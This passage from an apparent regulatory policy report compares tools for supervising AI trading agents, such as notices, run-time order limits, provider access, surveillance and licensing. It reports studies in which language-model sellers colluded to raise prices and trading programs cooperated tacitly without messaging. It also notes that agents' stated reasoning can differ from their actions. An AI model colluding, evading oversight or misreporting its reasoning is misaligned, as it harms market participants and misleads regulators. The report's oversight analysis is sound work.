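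Language models can collude to push prices up. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had language models act as buyers and sellers in repeated auctions. Sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, and they colluded sooner and more strongly under pressure to increase profits. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion. Mixing two companies' models among the sellers did not always reduce it.

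Agents that never communicate can also make the same mistake at once. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. The more capable two models were on average, the more the remaining parts of their trades moved together. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. The sample is small, because all 21 pairs came from the same seven models.

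The effect on a market depends on some simple mathematics. If N agents each make errors with variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is:

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the part of the variance that is divided by N but does not change ρσ². Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. On those figures, the variance of the average error would be 0.011 with ten agents and 0.010 with a thousand. If the errors were independent, a thousand agents would reduce the variance to about 0.00002.

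Ross and colleagues then simulated a market. Prices followed the asset's true value more closely when language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when all the traders were language models and read the same eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, pricing errors were five to seven times the baseline. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so this was a harsher test than ordinary bad news. The market simulations also used fairly small or old models.

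Other findings are mixed. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language-model agents moved towards the competitive outcome less well than markets of people did. Ren and colleagues cite Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than human subjects did. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found no studies of the combined effect of many agents on markets at scale. The danger is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it in a large stock market.

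When a firm uses a team of agents, an investigator also has to find out which agent caused a failure. Ren and colleagues cite a test in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the decisive step in only 14.2%. The test was not about finance, but a broker whose research agent briefs a trading agent would face the same question after a bad trade.

### Reliance on a few providers

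Firms have a financial reason to choose the same model. On DXRG's second platform, 86 of the 91 agents active on one day in July 2026 used the same inexpensive Chinese model. DXRG replayed 416 past trading situations with three models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. The test cost $8.25 with the inexpensive model and $203.61 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

If most firms relied on the same AI supplier, one faulty update could affect them all at once. The FSB found that dependence on outside suppliers and correlations between markets are among the hardest risks to monitor because authorities have so little data. Even with good data, counting suppliers wouldn't fully measure the risk, since Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies also make similar errors.

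### Five tests for a tool

These changes suggest five questions about any supervisory tool:

- Does its workload grow with the number of firms or with the number of agents?
- Does it act at machine speed, before the agent's next action?
- Does it still work after the model changes?
- Does it let the regulator see across firms?
- Does it reach the company that provides the model?

The table applies them to ten tools. Named-person accountability makes a particular senior manager answerable for an area of the firm's business. Provider access rights let a regulator or a firm obtain information from the company that provides a model.

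| Tool | Workload grows with | Machine speed | Survives model updates | Sees across firms | Reaches the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named-person accountability | Firms | No | Yes | No | Only through the firm |
| Pre-launch notice | Agents, and updates if they need notices | No | Only if updates need notices | Yes, if forms are comparable | No |
| Registration | Agents and updates | Only if an exchange can block registered agents | No, the firm must register again | Yes | No |
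| Periodic reports and inventories | Mostly firms | No | Partly; they go out of date | Yes, if the regulator collects them | No, but they can name it |
| Inspection | Firms visited | No | Only if the firm kept records of each version | Only in a thematic review | Only through the firm's contract |
| Incident reporting | Failures | No | Yes | Yes, if reports name the model | No |
| Human review | Agents' actions | No | Yes | No | No |
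| Run-time control | Agents' actions, but computers do the checking | Yes | Fixed limits do; other checks need retesting | Only at an exchange | No |
| Provider access rights | Providers, or contracts if each firm negotiates | No | Yes, if they include notice of changes | Yes, if the regulator holds them | Yes |
| Regulators' surveillance software | Trading volume, but computers do the sorting | Possible with live data | Yes | Yes | No |

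No tool passes all five tests. Those that act quickly usually see only one firm, and those that see many firms usually report late.

### Notices, registers and returns

Paperwork can grow quickly if firms must notify the regulator every time an AI agent's model changes. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a regulator supervises 300 firms, each firm runs 20 agents, and each agent's model changes 12 times a year. The regulator would receive 300 × 20 × 12 = 72,000 notices a year. Reading each one for half an hour would take 36,000 hours, or about 20 full-time staff working 1,800 hours a year.

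A materiality threshold would sharply reduce the number of notices by requiring them only for significant changes. The regulator could count only agents that advise clients or place orders, say five per firm, and only updates that noticeably change what the agent does, say two of the 12.

| Rule | Notices a year | Hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update to every agent | 72,000 | 36,000 | 20 |
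| Every update to agents that advise or trade | 18,000 | 9,000 | 5 |
| Material updates to agents that advise or trade | 3,000 | 1,500 | Less than 1 |
| The same rule with ten times as many agents | 30,000 | 15,000 | About 8 |

The last row shows that, even with a threshold, the work grows with the number of agents. The threshold also leaves 69,000 of the original 72,000 updates unreported. If one in a thousand of the unreported updates harmed clients, the regulator would receive no warning of 69 harmful updates a year.

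Firms would also need a way to measure whether a change is material. A broker could run 500 test cases on the old and new versions of a model and send a notice if more than 5% of the decisions differed. But if a model gives the same answer only 90% of the time when a case is rerun, about 10% of its decisions would differ even without an update. The broker would therefore need to run the old version twice to measure this variation, and report only changes well above it.

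An agent's purpose can also change. A research assistant becomes a trading agent if someone connects it to the order system. Ren and colleagues suggest basing an agent's risk rating on what it actually does, including the tools it calls, how often it acts, the size of its orders and how often people overrule it. A firm could collect this information automatically and notify the regulator when an agent reaches a set threshold, such as placing its first order.

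Registration has the same workload problem as notices and takes more work per agent, because someone has to approve each one. Its main advantage is that, as in India, tags on orders can let an exchange identify and stop a single registered algorithm.

The volume of periodic returns grows much more slowly. The 300 firms would send 300 returns a year whether they ran 20 agents each or 200, although more agents would make each return longer. If firms listed every agent's model, version and authority to trade in a standard electronic form, the regulator could find out in minutes how many firms relied on one provider. That information might be a year old, so returns are better for monitoring slow changes, such as growing reliance on one provider, than for urgent questions, such as which agents are selling today.

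### Managers, reviewers and inspectors

Named-person accountability takes little effort from the regulator, because each manager supervises the firm's agents on the regulator's behalf. The same manager remains accountable when a provider updates the model or replaces it overnight. However, the manager knows only about one firm, and may learn about a problem after the agent has acted thousands of times.

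Human review can cover only a small share of an agent's actions. According to Linklaters, the FSB's June 2026 draft ties the amount of human oversight to factors including an AI system's importance, risk and autonomy. This is a sensible way to allocate reviewers' time. A broker could have people approve a client's new mandate, any order above a limit and any change to an agent's permissions, and leave small, routine orders to software.

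The number of inspections needed grows with the number of firms, but each inspection gets harder as the number of agents rises. In the hypothetical market of 300 firms, inspectors visiting 30 firms a year would reach at most 600 of the 6,000 agents. They would also need records good enough to reconstruct a trade. None of the studies Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded all five items they looked for: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between each order and its purpose, the model version, and any human intervention.

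Supervisors could make those five items a standard examination package, so inspectors could compare agents across firms. Ren and colleagues also propose an AI auditor to sort through the records. It would have read-only access, run on a different family of models from the agent it checks, and leave the final judgement to a person. This could let the same number of inspectors look at many more trades. Inspectors should rely mainly on records from outside the agent, such as a broker's confirmations, because an agent's stated reasoning doesn't always match what it does.

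Incident reports would be much more useful if they named the model and its version. If one broker reports odd advice from a chatbot, the problem is local, but if 15 brokers using the same model report it within two days, the regulator has probably found a fault at the provider and could warn other firms that use the model. A shared fault would produce many reports at once, but software could group them. Firms would still have to notice the fault before they could report it.

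### Limits that act on each order

Like human reviewers, run-time controls can stop an action before it happens, but they work at machine speed. Singapore's SAFR proposal is an example, and there is evidence for the approach from elsewhere.

Barton and colleagues estimated that if DXRG's software had attached two fixed exits to every position, one after a 2% loss and one after a 4% gain, the average result would have been 0.39 percentage points better per position than when the agents chose their own exits. The agents would still have lost money. A limit built into the order system can therefore reduce losses, but it doesn't make up for poor trading decisions.

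The limit also has to work. In one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their intended protective exit. A safer design would place both the order and its protective exit, or neither. An inspector could check whether the control exists and how many orders went out without it.

Ren and colleagues describe another design, in which ordinary software checks each order against fixed rules and then issues a single-use token, without which the order can't go out. In a small test, the software rejected all 36 attempts at an unauthorised action and passed all eight valid orders. The rules don't depend on which model proposed the order, so they would still apply after the model is updated.

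Stopping an agent can leave a task half done, such as a rebalancing where it has sold the shares but not bought the bonds. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a 2026 discussion paper from the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), includes finishing interrupted work and reconciling the results as part of recovery. A broker could test this in a drill by stopping an agent halfway through a set of trades and timing how long staff take to finish them.

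A limit at one firm can't prevent many firms from selling at once. An exchange can do more, since all the orders for a share pass through it or a few competing venues. For example, it could slow down orders tagged as coming from agents when their combined selling passed a threshold. That would protect the market for a few minutes but could delay a client with a good reason to sell, so the exchange would have to set the threshold carefully.

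### Access to the model provider

A regulator that deals with providers directly can avoid much of the paperwork. If the 6,000 agents run on ten models and each model changes 12 times a year, the regulator would receive 120 notices a year from the providers instead of 72,000 from the firms. At ten hours each, one full-time employee could read them all in less than a year. But a provider doesn't know how its update affects each broker's agent, so firms would still have to retest their own agents.

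In the five regimes, access usually depends on the firm's contract with the provider, even in Malaysia, where access terms are compulsory. A regulator in one small market has little bargaining power over a developer abroad. Several regulators could ask together, through IOSCO or the FSB, for terms such as advance notice of changes, the right to stay on an old version for a few months, and a contact for urgent faults.

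Regulators are taking more interest in technology suppliers. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), asked authorities to support the safe release of frontier models and asked firms to make sure that their critical suppliers are resilient (FSB, 2026). In November 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) addressed technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026). Developers can learn from such expectations what their financial customers will need, although the expectations don't give regulators the power to demand developers' test results.

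### Regulators' own surveillance software

Regulators are also starting to use AI to supervise firms. In December 2026, Davis reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communications. SEBI uses AI to check firms' advertisements and compliance reports, and Japan's FSA has used neural networks to study high-speed trading. Most authorities in IOSCO's survey still did not use AI in their monitoring.

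Analysing order data from every broker is the tool best suited to problems that cross firms. Ren and colleagues note that no single firm's records can show whether agents are herding or colluding. A regulator with all brokers' data could compare the share of traders buying a stock with the share it would expect if they had decided independently. Researchers have long used this method for human investors, but the survey found no study that had applied it to live trading by agents. The regulator would also need to know which orders came from agents, which is possible in India because orders from software carry tags.

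Regulators won't find the kind of cooperation that Dou, Goldstein and Ji described by searching communications, since the programs sent no messages. Software could look for its effects on trading instead. If programs punish each other, trading would be calm except for bursts of heavy trading after unusual price moves. Cooperation caused by a learning error has no such bursts and looks like ordinary caution, so it would be much harder to spot. A regulator would probably have to notice that a few traders earned unusually steady profits for years, and then rule out skill.

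Surveillance also creates work, because people have to investigate the alerts. If software examined a million orders a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have to clear 1,000 false alerts daily. Regulators should also avoid relying on the same model as the firms they watch, because a monitor that misreads a news story in the same way as the traders may not flag their orders.

### Whether existing accountability is enough

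Some regulators think rules that hold people responsible already cover agents. According to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), the FCA's Jessica Rusu said the regulator would apply its senior managers regime, which makes named managers answerable for parts of a firm, and its consumer duty, which requires firms to put retail customers' interests first.

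This view has a lot in its favour because the duties apply to any technology, so nobody has to decide whether a product counts as an agent, and the people closest to an agent have the strongest reason to control it. It is also early to build a larger system of rules. The research company Gartner predicted that firms across all industries would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, so a detailed licensing system might cover many products that never reach clients.

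But existing rules can have gaps. When American banking regulators replaced their guidance on managing models in April 2026, they left AI agents out of the new version, according to Ren and colleagues. In Britain, the Mills Review, a July 2026 study for the FCA, concluded that delegating tasks to AI would need careful analysis of areas such as authorisation, outsourcing and accountability, according to Lewis Silkin's summary (2026). Freshfields quotes the review's main point, that AI matters more "when it moves from supporting action to taking action". The FCA has kept its existing regimes and added expectations for agents.

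Supporters of existing accountability rules need to show that the responsible managers find problems in time. A regulator could test this at ten brokers by asking each manager to list, by the end of the day, the agents that can place orders and the model version behind each. It would then ask the broker to switch off one agent and finish its work by hand. If most passed both tests, the case for new rules would be much weaker.

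Regulators also need a way to deal with harm that no single manager caused, such as a price collapse when many firms' agents sell the same shares at once. Accountability for such harm works only if someone has a duty to monitor trading across all firms. At the moment, only the regulator or the exchange can fill that role.

### Identifiers, licences and tested limits

The opposite view is that agents need their own controls, such as identifiers, licences or limits that depend on test results. The arguments for each differ.

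An agent identifier is a code that links an agent's orders to the agent and the firm behind it. India's order tags do this for registered algorithms, and the "know your agent" protocol that MAS has proposed would do something similar for agents acting for clients. An identifier would be most useful if it also recorded the model and its version. After a sudden fall in prices, a regulator could then check whether the sellers used the same model without having to ask each broker, as it would today. Supporters have to show that regulators would analyse the data and that agents can't easily trade without an identifier. If a client gives an agent a password, the agent looks like a person, and the regulator would then see only the agents of careful firms that tag their orders.

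A licence would go further and forbid an agent to operate until an authority had approved it. People who advise clients or manage money often have to pass exams, but a one-time exam suits an agent less well because its model can be replaced. An agent licensed in January may have had five new models by June. A regulator that relicensed agents after each change would face the same 72,000 cases, with more work on each than reading a notice. The FSB's June 2026 draft had suggested that firms treat AI as "virtual employees", but the final text dropped the idea, 金融界 reported in Chinese.

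Licensing also depends on whether tests predict what an agent will do. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which a common measure of trading agents' risk-adjusted returns fell by 51% to 62% when the test covered a period after the models' training data ended. The models may have partly remembered past prices, so an examiner who tested agents on past markets could approve many that would do much worse in new ones. Supporters of licences have to show that agents that do well in tests cause fewer problems afterwards, and that approval comes before an agent is out of date.

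Tested limits are a middle course, in which an agent's authority grows with the evidence about it. Ren and colleagues describe three levels of assurance from another study, under which a claim about an agent may be one that the firm asserts, one that it has validated internally, or one that an independent assessor has verified. A regulator could attach a limit to each. These figures are illustrative:

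| Evidence about the agent | Largest order | Largest total for all clients in a day |
|---|---|---|
| The firm says it is safe | US$1,000 | US$100,000 |
| The firm's own independent testers have checked it | US$10,000 | US$2 million |
| An outside assessor has checked it | US$50,000 | US$20 million |

After a material update, the agent would drop back one level until someone had tested the new version. The firm could keep using the agent in the meantime, which a licensing system might not allow. Software would enforce the limits on every order.

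This approach fits DXRG's experience that limits in the order system work better than instructions to the agent. Firms and outside assessors would also do the testing, so the regulator wouldn't have to examine most agents. But the firm pays the assessor, who may not want to disappoint a customer. A small broker that couldn't afford an assessor would be stuck at the lower limits even if its agent was excellent.

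Supporters of the limits would have to show in a trial that they catch mistakes without blocking too much ordinary trading. Several brokers could run the same kind of agent for six months, with tested limits on half of the accounts and the firms' usual controls on the other half. The regulator would then compare unsuitable trades, losses from errors, blocked orders and the cost per account. The regulator should change the model at least once during the trial, because firms most need the limits to work after an update.
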